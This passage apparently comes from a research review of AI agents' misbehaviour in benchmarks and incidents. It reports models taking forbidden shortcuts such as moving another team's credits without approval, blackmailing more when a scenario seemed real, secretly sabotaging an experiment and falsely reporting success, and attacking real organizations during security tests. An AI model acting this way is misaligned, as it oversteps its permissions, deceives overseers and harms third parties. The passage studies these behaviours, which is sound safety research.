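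Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates, because two judging models agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The benchmark also measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested actions instead in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The rate depended on the conditions, and the table shows some of them.

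| Conditions | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are good evidence that incentives matter, since models almost never took a shortcut that didn't help with the task. This supports P1 and suggests that an isolated system will mostly leave alone resources it has no use for. But the models differed even when their incentives were the same. Two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. In the budget task, when the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and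 left the task unfinished.

The high rate in the third row suggests that isolation can itself be dangerous. If an enclosure keeps out something the task requires, a model can't finish the task honestly, and these models were most likely to break rules in that condition. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position, since most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

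Operators can reduce this pressure by giving the system an acceptable way to stop. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the blocked tasks and saw shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. When they added an approved way to report the obstacle, the number fell to four. Simply reminding the models of the policy worked equally well.

Other benchmarks put models under more pressure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe one, PropensityBench (2025), in which models often chose dangerous simulated tools. They warn against comparing rates between studies, because each counts different behavior. Their own low rate came from ordinary tasks with little at stake, so it may be better evidence about everyday office work than about a system with a great deal to gain.

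### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes an experiment may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. This suggests tests can make models look safer than they are. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it believes, and the runs it called real may have differed in other ways.

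Researchers later looked for models that raised the suspicion unprompted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, and the model took a shortcut in one of them. They can't rule out suspicions that the models never wrote down.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe a simulated AI laboratory in which the model objects to an experiment it has to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the crucial data with zeros and reporting success. In 12 of the 20 runs it wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspicion doesn't seem to have made much difference. Ten of the twelve models never sabotaged the experiment secretly, though many interfered openly.

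Models can also say they are in a test when they aren't. This happened in security tests that Anthropic had accidentally left connected to the internet. In its first report, Anthropic accepted that the models had attacked real organizations because they believed everything was simulated, but it withdrew this explanation after a longer investigation. It reran parts of Claude Mythos 5's work with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

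Anthropic again found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, so Mythos 5's search for money fits the first kind of system in the table of dispositions, which seeks resources when they would help. The company believes a working enclosure would have prevented the incidents, but its pre-release tests had not shown that the models would behave this way once they had a connection.

Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with a real connection.
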